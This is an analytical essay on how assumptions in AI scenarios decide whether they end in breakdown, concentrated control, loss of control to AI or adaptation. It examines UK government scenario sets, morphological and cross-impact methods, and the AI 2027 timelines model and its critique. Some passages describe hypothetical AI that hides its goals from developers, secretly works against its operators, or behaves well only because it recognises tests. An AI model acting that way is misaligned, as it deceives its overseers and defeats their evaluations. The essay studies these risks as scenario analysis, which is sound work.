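# How the assumptions in AI scenarios decide whether they end in social breakdown, control or neither

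## What an AI scenario claims and what it assumes

An AI scenario describes how a society could change, starting from the present, as AI systems take over more of the work, research and decisions that people handle now. Some scenarios end with failed governments and empty shops, some with a few people or a machine permanently in charge, and some with most people richer and working less. In AI 2027 and AI 2040, the outcome depends on who controls advanced AI, while in the Citrini memo it depends on who keeps work and income.

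Every AI scenario starts from assumptions about how fast AI improves, who owns it and what governments do about it. An author who changes two or three of them can reach the opposite ending with equally careful reasoning, so readers have to identify the assumptions before they can judge the ending.

### Scenario, forecast, plan, thought experiment

Climate researchers have argued about the word "scenario" for longer than AI researchers have, and their definition is useful here. In the *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research, a scenario is a plausible account of one possible future. Its author works it out from assumptions about driving forces and key relationships, and these assumptions must not contradict one another. "Plausible" is a weak condition in this definition. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating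 scenarios by computer, takes it to mean only that the scenario can happen.

Scenarios are easy to confuse with forecasts, plans and thought experiments. Asking what would prove each one wrong helps tell them apart. The examples below treat one subject, AI and office jobs, in all four ways.

| Kind | Invented example | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "There is a 20% chance that US unemployment passes 10% before 2031." | Events. One outcome settles little against a 20% claim, so the test is the forecaster's record over many claims. |
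| Scenario | "If AI does most office work by 2030 and Congress passes no new benefits, unemployment passes 10% and tax revenue falls." | A gap in the reasoning: the assumptions contradict each other, or the ending does not follow from them. |
| Plan | "Congress will extend unemployment insurance first, so that families keep their homes." | Failure in practice: nobody can carry it out, or they do and families lose their homes anyway. |
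| Thought experiment | "Suppose machines did all work for nothing. Would anyone still have to earn a living?" | A flaw in the principle it illustrates. The premise may be impossible without harm. |

According to the IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, a projection becomes a forecast as soon as someone calls it "most likely". Some authors also call their best guess a scenario, so a work's title doesn't reliably show which of the two it is. When an author attaches a probability or a date to a scenario, the result is both a conditional claim and a forecast. These can fail separately, because the conditional claim depends on sound reasoning and the forecast depends on what actually happens.

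Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who became the best-known futurist of his day, and his colleague Anthony Wiener wrote both scenarios and forecasts. Their book *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) lists one hundred areas in which they thought innovation would "almost certainly occur" within thirty-three years. The list includes cheap home video recording and human hibernation lasting months or years. Unlike a scenario, it gave readers separate items that anyone could check in the year 2000, and Muehlhauser (2016) later checked forecasts from the book in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*.

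Some scenarios can be mistaken for plans because they work backwards from an outcome. In the Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, Kahn contrasts extrapolation from present trends with a goal-seeking approach, in which the author picks a future to reach or avoid and then works out which events could lead there. The result looks like a plan, but nobody has committed to carrying out any of it. Kahn and Wiener thought that scenarios could also serve some of the purposes of thought experiments, by illustrating a principle in simplified form. But they held that a scenario has to start from some reasonable version of the present to seem plausible, a condition that doesn't apply to a pure thought experiment.

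### Four endings

- **Breakdown**: institutions can no longer keep order, supply or income going for most people.
- **Concentrated human control**: a small group of people rules through AI, and nobody can remove them.
- **Loss of control to AI**: AI systems, not people, settle what happens, and people cannot reverse it.
- **Adaptation**: institutions change enough to keep order, supply and income going for most people, who can still undo decisions and replace those who made them.

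Breakdown depends on whether institutions work, while the two control endings depend on who decides, so a regime that houses and feeds everybody can still be a case of concentrated human control. Irreversibility matters a great deal in both control endings. A government that uses AI to win one election and then loses the next has not reached concentrated control. Similarly, a city that lets software run its traffic lights has not lost control to AI if the council can switch the software off. A society that ends up poorer but still governs itself counts as having adapted.

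One ending can also lead to another. Breakdown might allow a small group to seize power, or society might recover from it. The label a scenario gets therefore depends partly on the year in which its story ends.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that uses scenarios to study AI risk, concentrates on threats to humanity's whole future: extinction, permanent disempowerment and dystopia. Much of what this report counts as breakdown is not on that list, because societies can recover from it. Extinction would be the extreme case of either breakdown or loss of control to AI, depending on its cause.

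### Three kinds of assumption

A household has $6,000 in savings, brings in $3,000 a month and spends $3,200. At that rate, the savings run out after 30 months. Someone could predict from this that the household will collapse. The arithmetic would be correct, but the prediction depends on income and spending staying the same.

The figures are *input assumptions*, values that the author supplies. The money lasts 60 months if spending is $3,100 and 15 months if it is $3,400. Within that range, changing the inputs changes when the money runs out, but not whether it does.

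But the author has also held income at $3,000 for the whole period. That is a *boundary assumption*, a choice of what to hold fixed or leave out. Suppose that after five months, with $5,000 left, one member of the household takes a Saturday job that pays $250 a month. The household now gains $50 a month instead of losing $200, and the collapse never happens. The original ending depended on the assumption that nobody would earn more, which the author probably never wrote down.

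*Structural assumptions* are about which causes and feedbacks the scenario contains. In the first version, the household does nothing as its savings run down. If it instead cuts spending by $250 a month once savings fall to $3,000, which happens in month 15, it starts saving $50 a month without any new income. This is a balancing feedback, which works against the change that triggered it. A different author might instead add a reinforcing feedback, in which the household borrows when its savings are gone, interest adds to its spending, and it has to borrow more.

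The IPCC's definition covers two of the three kinds of assumption, since its driving forces are inputs and its key relationships are structure. The IPCC's baseline scenarios provide an example of the third, a boundary assumption. IPCC (2014) explains that they assume no climate policies beyond those already in force or legislated. They are "counterfactual constructions" meant to show what would happen without further effort, not predictions. An AI scenario in which half the workforce loses its wages over ten years while tax and benefit law stays unchanged is a baseline in the same sense. Such a scenario is reasonable to write, but it is a mistake for the author or the reader to treat it as a prediction.

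### If these assumptions, then this ending

The oceanographer Roger Revelle gave an example of that mistake in the discussions printed in *Toward the Year 2000*. In 1935 an official planning body projected that the United States would have 165 million people by 1990, but it already had 190 million by 1965. The man who organised the work had pointed out that the figure would hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued. "Everybody bought his prediction, paying no attention to the rider," Revelle said. The later growth refuted the unconditional prediction that readers took from the work, but not the conditional claim it had made.

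Even a flawless scenario supports only a statement of the form "if these assumptions, then this ending". To believe the ending on the strength of the scenario, a reader needs reasons to believe the assumptions, and reasons to believe each step that leads from them to the ending. Write A for the assumptions taken together and E for the ending. Then

$$P(E) = P(A)\,P(E \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(E \mid \text{not } A).$$

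The author's reasoning bears on $P(E \mid A)$, the chance of the ending given the assumptions. If the reasoning is good and this chance is 80%, but the assumptions have only a 10% chance of all being true, the scenario contributes 8 percentage points to the probability of its ending. A gripping story can raise a reader's confidence in the 80% without changing the 10%.

Critics of scenarios tend to forget the second term, which covers all the other routes to the same ending. Showing that the assumptions of a breakdown scenario are false rules out one route to breakdown, but does not show that society is safe from it. Likewise, refuting a scenario in which AI creates abundance does not show that abundance won't happen.

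*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends the conditional form for forecasts as well, so that decision-makers can see what their choices would change.

### From Kahn to Wack to Dator

Kahn began using scenarios at RAND, a think tank that the US Air Force created. The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?* recounts that he applied them to the possible use of hydrogen bombs, for which there was no case history to study. He and Wiener later defined scenarios as attempts to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged", in a text reproduced as the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*.

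That definition puts the situation first and the events second. A scenario built this way shows that its ending could be reached, but not how many other sequences of events would end differently. Kahn and Wiener knew this, and answered the charge that scenarios lose touch with reality by saying that nobody should use them to predict. They valued plausibility but warned against keeping to the most plausible events, because things that few people would have believed beforehand keep happening. The warning is sound, but an author can use it to defend almost any odd step.

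Pierre Wack brought the method into business. He worked for the oil company Shell in France, knew Kahn's approach, and later ran scenario planning for the whole group with Edward Newland. In *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), his account of those years, he puts most weight on separating what is uncertain from what is already settled. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, for example, something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares some days after that.

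Wack's team looked for the equivalent in oil. They found that no major exporter had both ample reserves and ample ability to spend the income. The countries with the most oil, like Saudi Arabia, would therefore have good reason to leave some of it in the ground. In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers two families of scenarios, one in which supply was disrupted and one in which there was somehow enough oil.

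The second family contained the scenario most useful for judging AI scenarios today. Many managers expected growth to go on as before, so the team wrote down what would have to be true for that to happen. It would take three miracles. Explorers would have to find enough oil everywhere at once, including 13 million barrels a day from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. Producing countries would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers. And with no spare capacity left, there would have to be no wars, accidents or unexpected peaks in demand. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the necessary reserves. If three provinces were independent, the chance of success in all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%, and the other two miracles would still have to happen. Wack had shown that the comfortable expectation of continued growth,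 which seemed to assume nothing, depended on many assumptions.

The disruption scenarios put the oil crisis in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, but it came in the autumn of 1973. Their reasoning about why producers would hold oil back stood up well. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), planning of this kind has never really been about prediction, but Wack's team did make a bold forecast. He writes that by 1973 they knew a sharp price rise would come and were unsure only of its timing, its size and how everyone would react.

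The benefit of the scenarios to Shell is less certain than the popular account suggests. Shell's history of its scenario work (2013) describes decision-makers who were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". But Wack reports that in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on them. Wack's figure seems the better evidence, since he had reason to want a higher one.

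Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, came at the subject from the other end, by collecting the futures that other people had imagined. In Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, he recalls meeting flatly incompatible accounts of what was coming, all of which "somehow made sense if one accepted their initial premises". He stopped looking for the true one and sorted them. Nearly everything, he found, went into one of four piles:

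- *Continued growth*, the official view of nearly every government, in which the economy keeps expanding.
- *Collapse*, from whatever cause, into extinction or a lower stage of development.
- *Discipline*, in which people judge growth to be harmful or impossible to sustain, and organise society around survival, fair distribution or a set of fundamental values.
- *Transformation*, in which technology, including robotics and AI, remakes human life and perhaps humanity itself.

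Dator insists that none of the four futures is a best or worst case, and that in the long run all are equally probable. The first point is a good rule for workshops because it stops people from dismissing a future before they have thought about it. No evidence supports the second, and sorting futures into four categories does not make each one 25% likely.

Dator's piles also do not match the four endings above one for one. Collapse is close to breakdown. A community may freely choose discipline, which becomes concentrated human control only if a small group imposes it and nobody can remove that group. Loss of control to AI would be a dark version of transformation. One future Dator gave his students has artificially intelligent, genetically engineered beings doing almost all the work, with humans as one intelligence among many. Another has the rich living in walled cities during a long depression.

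The types of future that appear in AI scenarios are much older than the current technology. Bezold (2009), in *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures*, notes that Dator had by then been using his four types of future for three decades. A set of scenarios from 2003, reissued in The Millennium Project's *Science and Technology 2025 Global Scenarios* (2012), included one called "S&T Develops a Mind of Its Own" and another called "Backlash". Both could pass for AI scenarios written this year. Kahn traced the expectation of catastrophe, and of slow decay from a lost golden age, back through most of recorded thought.

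An AI scenario that ends in collapse, or in a strictly ordered society, follows a standard story type with a new cause at the start. This doesn't count against the scenario, but it is a reason to read the steps between the cause and the ending slowly. Most readers already know how a collapse story goes, so they can fill in a missing step from memory without noticing that the author never argued for it.

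## Building a set of scenarios from uncertain factors

A single scenario has only one ending, so planners who want to prepare for several futures use a set, as Wack's team did at Shell. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has written such a set for AI, and the UK government has written two. Anyone building a set has to choose a few scenarios from a very large number of possible combinations of uncertain factors. That choice can shape what readers believe even if every scenario is sound, because someone who sees four bad endings out of five will easily conclude that a bad ending is likely.

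The British sets are useful to study because the officials who built them explained their method. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains five scenarios that they built with more than 70 experts in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated them in June 2026.

### From 27 uncertainties to 32 combinations

The Government Office for Science's 2023 team began with 27 factors in AI's future that seemed both important and hard to predict, such as whether people will be able to control advanced systems and how much companies will invest. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each one, it set two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Capability, for example, runs from gradual improvement to an early general AI that can set its own goals. Five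 uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. The office described the paired extremes as "unrealistically binary" and restored the detail when it wrote the scenario stories.

Grouping the factors limits what the set can show, because factors under one heading vary together. At the safe end of the 2023 safety axis, AI systems work reliably and follow widely accepted values. At the unsafe end, safety work lags behind and the systems follow the values of a limited group. Neither end describes AI that works reliably for a limited group, which concentrated human control would need. None of the five axes measures whether institutions can cope, so breakdown can enter only when somebody writes the scenario's story.

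### Striking out pairs

The team used morphological analysis, a method for problems with many parts that are hard to measure, to cut down the 32 combinations. The analyst draws a grid with one column for each factor and lists the factor's possible conditions in that column. A scenario takes one condition from each column. The analyst then checks whether each pair of conditions could hold in the same world and drops every scenario containing a pair that couldn't.

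Working with pairs of conditions instead of full combinations saves a great deal of labour. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) combined 14 factors, ten with three possible conditions each and four with four. That gives 15,116,544 combinations, far too many to read, but only 981 pairs of conditions from different factors.

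The British grid of 2023 has 40 such pairs, and each pair that the experts strike out removes 8 of the 32 combinations, with some overlap. Four strikes can be enough to leave exactly 13, the number on the team's shortlist. Suppose the experts rule out these four:

- high capability with open access
- open access with safe AI
- safe AI with low global cooperation
- low global cooperation with widespread use

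The four are only an illustration, but each conflicts with a link that the experts in 2023 considered strongly coherent. For instance, they thought open access goes with less safe AI, because authorities find it harder to regulate systems spread among many users.

Among the 13 combinations left in this example, five have highly capable AI, and in two of those it is safe. The experts also linked high capability with less safe AI, reasoning that safety rules lag behind. Ruling out "high capability with safe AI" for that reason would leave 11 combinations, three of them with highly capable AI, which is unsafe in all three. A reader would then see that highly capable AI is always unsafe in these scenarios, but only because of one judgement about one pair.

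The real team can't have pruned this way, because three of its five published scenarios contain at least one of the four pairs. "Unpredictable Advanced AI", for example, combines the highest capability with the most open access. The Government Office for Science looked only for combinations that were "particularly implausible or incoherent", which is a looser and better standard. If two conditions rarely occur together, that is a reason to give a scenario that combines them a low probability. If a workshop deletes the scenario instead, later readers can't tell that it was ever an option.

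Pairwise checks also miss contradictions that appear only when three conditions are combined. Steady employment, steady output and rising output per worker are an example. Any two of these can happen together, but not all three, because if each worker produces 20% more and employment stays the same, output rises by 20%.

The experts then voted on the 13 scenarios to help choose the final five, from 1,287 possible sets. In the example above, AI is unsafe in nine of the 13 and safe in four, so without changing any scenario, one group of voters could pick a set in which AI is never safe, and another could pick a set in which it is safe in four of the five. The team wanted five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". That is a sensible rule for a workshop, but it means that the share of scenarios ending in trouble does not measure the chance of trouble.

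### A stricter test: cross-impact balances

A pairwise check rules out a scenario only if two of its conditions cannot occur together. Cross-impact balances, a method that the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, also require the rest of the scenario to favour each condition over its alternatives.

Experts score how strongly each condition promotes or hinders every condition of the other factors, typically from −3 to +3. Write $C_{ij}(a,b)$ for the score that condition $a$ of factor $i$ gives to condition $b$ of factor $j$, and $z_i$ for the condition that factor $i$ has in the scenario. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor $j$ and every alternative condition $b$,

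$$\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}(z_i, z_j) \;\ge\; \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}(z_i, b).$$

In words, the analyst adds up the pushes on each factor and checks that no other condition would get a higher total.

A small example with invented scores has three factors: AI progress (fast or slow), global cooperation (high or low) and security (strong or weak).

| Influence | Push towards high cooperation | Push towards strong security |
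|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | −2 | −2 |
| Slow progress | +1 | +2 |
| High cooperation | – | +3 |
| Low cooperation | – | −3 |

Low cooperation and weak security receive the same scores with the signs reversed. No other factor affects AI progress, so it can be fast or slow. Security has no effect on cooperation.

If progress is fast, high cooperation scores −2 and low cooperation scores +2, so cooperation is low. Strong security then scores −2 − 3 = −5, so security is weak. If progress is slow, cooperation is high and security is strong. Only two of the eight combinations remain, and in this set fast progress always goes with weak security.

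The −2 for the effect of fast progress on cooperation represents an arms race. But the Government Office for Science notes in its 2026 report that highly capable AI could also push governments to cooperate. If the experts change that score from −2 to +1, fast progress leads to high cooperation, strong security scores −2 + 3 = +1, and both surviving scenarios have strong security, so changing one score reverses the ending. A pairwise check would keep all eight combinations with either score, because none of the pairs is impossible.

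The stricter test takes more work. Six factors with five levels each need 750 scores, while the pairwise check needs 375 yes-or-no answers. The stricter test also rejects worlds that are still changing, such as one where AI has advanced quickly and security hasn't declined yet, although a society could spend years in that state. Its advantage is that a critic can find the −2 in the table, dispute it and redo the sum.

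### The five scenarios of 2026

For the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty instead of including it under adoption. Six factors give 64 combinations if each has two levels, and $5^6 = 15{,}625$ on the report's scale of 1 to 5. The five published scenarios are about 0.03% of those 15,625 combinations. Four of the five are revised versions of 2023 scenarios, so the 2023 vote still shapes the set. The Office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

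| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A 5 means a high level of whatever the column names, so it is good for security and bad for labour displacement. The scores come from the scenario headings. An annex to the report gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3.

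In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. Slow Burn has few job losses and little growth. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, which helps both businesses and attackers. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. People stay involved in most tasks in Augmented Growth, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate whole jobs, only half of the displaced workers find new ones, and unemployment rises to recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, hides its goals from its developers and controls critical systems.

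Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy describe almost the same machines, but comparing them can't show what separates a good labour market from a bad one, because labour displacement is one of the axes. The authors set it at 2 in one scenario and 4 in the other before explaining how it came about. When an outcome serves as an axis, part of the ending is an input. The explanations may still be good, but they need evidence from outside the scenarios.

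The range of scores on an axis can also build in a conclusion. Even the lowest capability score, 1, means AI "substantially more capable" than today's, and an adoption score of 1 means widespread use. The report then lists among its key findings that capabilities and adoption will continue to increase. The Government Office for Science has separate evidence for both, including trends in computing power and user numbers. That all five scenarios agree adds nothing to this evidence, because no score allows capabilities or adoption to stay at today's level.

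### Is there any very capable AI that stays under control?

Take-Off is the only scenario that scores 5 for capability, and it scores 1 for security. A reader could take this to mean that the set has no scenario in which people control very capable AI, or even that the British government expects the most capable AI to escape.

The first reading is right only if "very capable" means superintelligent. The AI at capability 3 far outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and mathematics, and completes tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. Most people would call that very capable, but both scenarios at this level have strong security, with scores of 5 and 4. Average security rises from 3 at the lowest capability level to 4.5 at the middle level, then falls to 1 at the highest.

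However, the set doesn't include a controlled superintelligence. With six axes and five levels, 3,125 combinations have capability at 5, and 1,250 of these have security at 4 or 5, but none of those 1,250 are in the set. Readers can compare two scenarios at capability 1, and two at capability 3, to see how much depends on factors other than capability. Take-Off is the only scenario at capability 5, so readers can't tell from the set whether its harm comes from the capability or from the weak security.

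The gap came about when the Government Office for Science merged the two 2023 scenarios with capability at 5 because they overlapped. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" had safety at 4 and use at 5. Its AI had passed the agreed checks, but evaluators couldn't tell whether it behaved well only because it recognised the tests. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" had safety at 1, but use at only 2. Each scenario had a feature that limited the danger. Take-Off has neither, because it combines the low safety of the second with roughly the high use of the first. The Office explains that it lowered the safety score from 4 to 1 to reflect the scenario's themes more accurately. This means it chose the score to fit the story, although the procedure is supposed to derive the story from the scores.

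The 2026 report leans in the same direction when it describes how the axes affect each other, linking higher capability with lower security and lower capability with higher security. In 2023 the experts linked lower capability with *less* safe AI, because misuse could still grow. The 2026 report repeats that explanation almost word for word but gives it for the opposite link, although it supports the 2023 one.

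A set of scenarios meant to stretch policy needs unlikely combinations, including a controlled superintelligence by 2030. The Office could fairly call that combination unlikely, since its report states that no known method makes AI systems reliably do what their operators intend, and it expects dangerous capabilities to arrive before a robust solution. But a superintelligence that obeys its owners is the usual route to concentrated human control. In Take-Off, a partnership between the US government and leading companies has extreme power, but its AI is secretly working against it, so an official can't use that story to test a rule about who may give orders to an obedient AI.

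The table shows only which scenarios the Office chose to describe, so it doesn't support the second reading, that the government expects the most capable AI to escape.

### The assumption about adoption, and the absent government

The Government Office for Science acknowledges several limitations. Society's response has no axis of its own, although public trust could be one of the most important factors in adoption. Shortages of computing power, data or energy could hold AI back in many futures, not just the slow ones. The time-horizon measurements that inform the faster scenarios mostly cover structured work, such as software engineering, rather than messier work.

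Another limitation, which directly affects the endings, is that the authors generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, because reliable systems have more uses and win more trust. All three scenarios with capability at 3 or above have adoption at 4 or 5. They acknowledge that laws, habits or restricted access could keep adoption low even when capability is high, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" was roughly such a scenario, with capability at 5 and adoption at 2, but the merger removed it. The 2026 set therefore has no future in which AI could do most office jobs but few employers use it that way.

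Both sets also leave out any new policy by the UK government. This is a boundary assumption like the one in the IPCC's baseline scenarios, and it is useful because officials can't test a policy against a scenario that already contains it. In 2023 the Government Office for Science concluded that all five scenarios should be difficult and left out any that were largely favourable, because most of its experts thought that a good outcome would require government action. It also said it was "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. When a research company showed the scenarios to 32 members of the public, its staff reminded them throughout that this choice was the reason none was especially positive. People who see the scenarios on a slide may not be told this.

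The exclusion is not complete in 2026. In Augmented Growth, the most hopeful scenario, the British government seems to act, since allies including the EU and the Five Eyes countries, one of which is the UK, agree on shared safety standards. In Transformation Economy, it introduces no new benefits or taxes even though unemployment is at the level of a recession. This difference in government action may partly explain why the two scenarios end differently.

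The Office defends its method by saying that scenarios exist to test policies, not to make predictions, and it puts the likelihood of each one outside the scope of its report. This answers much of the criticism. An engineer can test a bridge by loading it with forty lorries without predicting that it will ever carry that many. Similarly, a policy that fails in Take-Off has a weakness however likely Take-Off is, so the scenarios don't have to be a representative sample to reveal weaknesses.

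The defence doesn't cover every use of the scenarios. A policy that works in all five has been tested against only five of 15,625 possible combinations, and it may fail in one that nobody wrote up. Analysts can look for such failures by having a computer run thousands of combinations, a method called scenario discovery. Officials with a limited budget also need some idea of likelihood to decide which weakness to fix first. Nor does the defence apply to several of the key findings, because they are forecasts. One is that the market for the most advanced AI is expected to remain highly concentrated towards 2030. A reader can fairly ask for the evidence behind that forecast and check it against events.

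Users can narrow the set further, as the UK's Department of Health and Social Care did when it adapted the scenarios for its own planning. The Government Office for Science presents that work as a model for others. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some organisations from using AI in healthcare, and in Open Frontier, cultural expectations do the same. A health department that plans to rely on AI would have good reason to test its plans against both of the dropped scenarios.

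## Assuming how capable AI becomes, and how soon

The British scenarios of 2026 give AI a capability score for a single year, 2030. A year-by-year scenario also needs a date for each ability, and the date can matter as much to the ending as the ability, because the speed of change determines how long institutions have to react. If an occupation disappears over twenty years, many of its workers retire and few young people join, but if it disappears in two, few of its workers will have left beforehand and a legislature may still be arguing about what to do.

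### Capability, deployment and transformation

A date in a scenario can refer to any of three events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish them in a RAND report, which language models mostly drafted and researchers then checked. *Capability* starts when an AI system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* starts when widely used products or workflows include that ability. *Transformation* starts when the ability measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

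Scenarios move from what AI can do to how widely it is used and what effects it has, and the shift is easy to miss. A scenario might say that by 2028 AI can do an accountant's work, firms use AI for their accounts, and most accountants are out of work. Giving all three the same year assumes, usually without saying so, that firms adopt AI as soon as it can do the work and that accountants lose their jobs as soon as firms adopt it. Hopeful scenarios do this too. "AI designs a cancer drug in 2029" becomes "patients recover in 2029", with no mention of the trials, factories and hospitals needed in between.

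There is no single historical figure for the delays. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Software spreads faster than electric motors, but the number of users doesn't measure how much their work changes. In a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, experienced programmers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed they had been 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust scenarios that infer deployment from users' enthusiasm.

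Very capable AI might also shorten the delays by helping organisations to adopt it. Slow deployment protects people against only some of the endings. AI can't replace a worker until an employer uses it, so a slow rollout gives a welfare system time to adapt. But an AI system that can break into computer networks, or that works against its developer, could do great harm while only one company has it. For loss of control to AI, the date when AI becomes capable enough may therefore matter more than the date when it is widely used.

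### How the AI 2027 model reaches its date

The best-known model for forecasting when AI will reach particular capabilities accompanies AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the story, AI takes over a leading company's coding in 2027 and speeds up research on its own successors, and superintelligence follows within about a year. The team had mostly finished the story before METR published the data that the model extends.

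Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when a company will first have a "superhuman coder". They define it as AI that does the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer on 5% of the company's computing budget. Their simpler method relies on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It has five steps:

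1. Start from the 80% time horizon of a leading public model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, had one of 15 minutes.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was ten years of work and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.
3. Choose how long the horizon takes to double at first. METR's data gave about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards. The forecasters settled on 4.5.
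4. Choose what happens to later doublings. Lifland put 45% on each taking as long as the last, 45% on each taking 10% less time, and 10% on each taking 10% more. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%.
5. Speed up progress as AI begins to help with AI research, add about four months to make the coder fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models than they release.

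A computer repeats the calculation thousands of times with values from the forecasters' ranges. Both medians were in 2027, but Lifland's 80% range ran from 2025 to 2039.

The same document contains a more complicated method, which starts from a test of AI research engineering and adds time for each gap between the test and real work. The overall medians, which take into account both methods and outside factors, were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. All three are later than the year in the story. The forecast also assumes that no government or company deliberately slows development, which excludes one of the reactions that a scenario about society would need to consider.

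### One assumption, two very different dates

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on step 4. It is an illustration, not the full model, because it leaves out step 5 and uses single values instead of ranges. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If reaching a target takes $n$ doublings, the time in months is

$$t_{\text{exponential}} = 4.5\,n, \qquad t_{\text{faster}} = 4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{n-1}) = 45\,(1 - 0.9^n).$$

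A one-month task is 167 hours of work, or 668 times the starting horizon, which takes about 9.4 doublings.

| Target | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One-month task (167 hours) | 42 months | 28 months |
| Task a thousand times longer (about 83 working years) | 87 months | 39 months |
| Task of any length | No upper limit | Under 45 months |

The date depends more on the shape of the curve than on the data. The thousandfold harder target adds almost four years on the exponential curve but 11 months on the faster one, where no target takes longer than 45 months. That limit is the first doubling time divided by the 10% by which each later doubling time shrinks. The data inform the first doubling time, but the 10% is a judgement.

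The shape of the curve also affects how much a disagreement about the required horizon changes the forecast date. Lifland's required horizon for replacing a company's programmers was 80 times Jurkovic's. In the simplified calculation, this difference adds 28 months on the exponential curve but less than 8 on the faster one. Two forecasters can thus arrive at similar dates while disagreeing widely about how capable AI must be to replace those programmers.

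A scenario's ending depends on how much warning each curve gives. Suppose a government starts work on a new unemployment benefit when AI can do one-week tasks, and needs 24 months to begin paying it. Also suppose that mass layoffs start 18 months after AI can do one-month tasks, because employers take that long to adopt it. On the exponential curve, AI takes about 9 months to go from one-week to one-month tasks, so the layoffs start after 27 months and the benefit is ready in time. On the faster curve, AI takes 4 months, so the layoffs start after 22 months and the benefit arrives two months late.

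Changing the adoption delay can cancel the difference. The government is in time on both curves if employers need three years to adopt AI, and late on both if they need no time. An author who argues at length about the curve but says little about the adoption delay may therefore have settled the ending with an assumption they barely examined.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. One objection was that the faster curve reaches infinity on a date that depends on neither the target nor the starting horizon. If the first doubling takes the same time, an AI that can handle only a nanosecond of work today gets there on the same date as one that can handle 15 minutes. The original model also treated the 10% as certain, although it was one of the numbers that mattered most.

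titotal then showed how little the data could decide. Fitting the faster curve to METR's measurements gave a reduction of 8.4% per doubling, fairly close to the forecasters' 10%. But another curve, also with three adjustable numbers, fitted about equally well. The first gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the second a horizon of a few months. titotal drew six such curves in all, each with a plausible story behind it, and they put superhuman coding anywhere from 2026 to never.

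Lifland and his colleagues replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). They liked the six curves and agreed that many different lines fit the data. They argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, not simply as time passes. In the simplified calculation, starting ten doublings lower, at just under a second, would then make the first doubling take 13 months and move the date seven years later. This answers the nanosecond objection, but it doesn't make the target matter any more than before.

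They defended the faster curve with an argument that METR's researchers had also made. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would never drop below 80% success, so its horizon would be infinite, and a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity. If such an AI is built, growth in the horizon must therefore speed up beforehand. The logic seems right to me, but it doesn't establish when that would happen.

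 Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, which Lifland and his colleagues call conceivable but unlikely.

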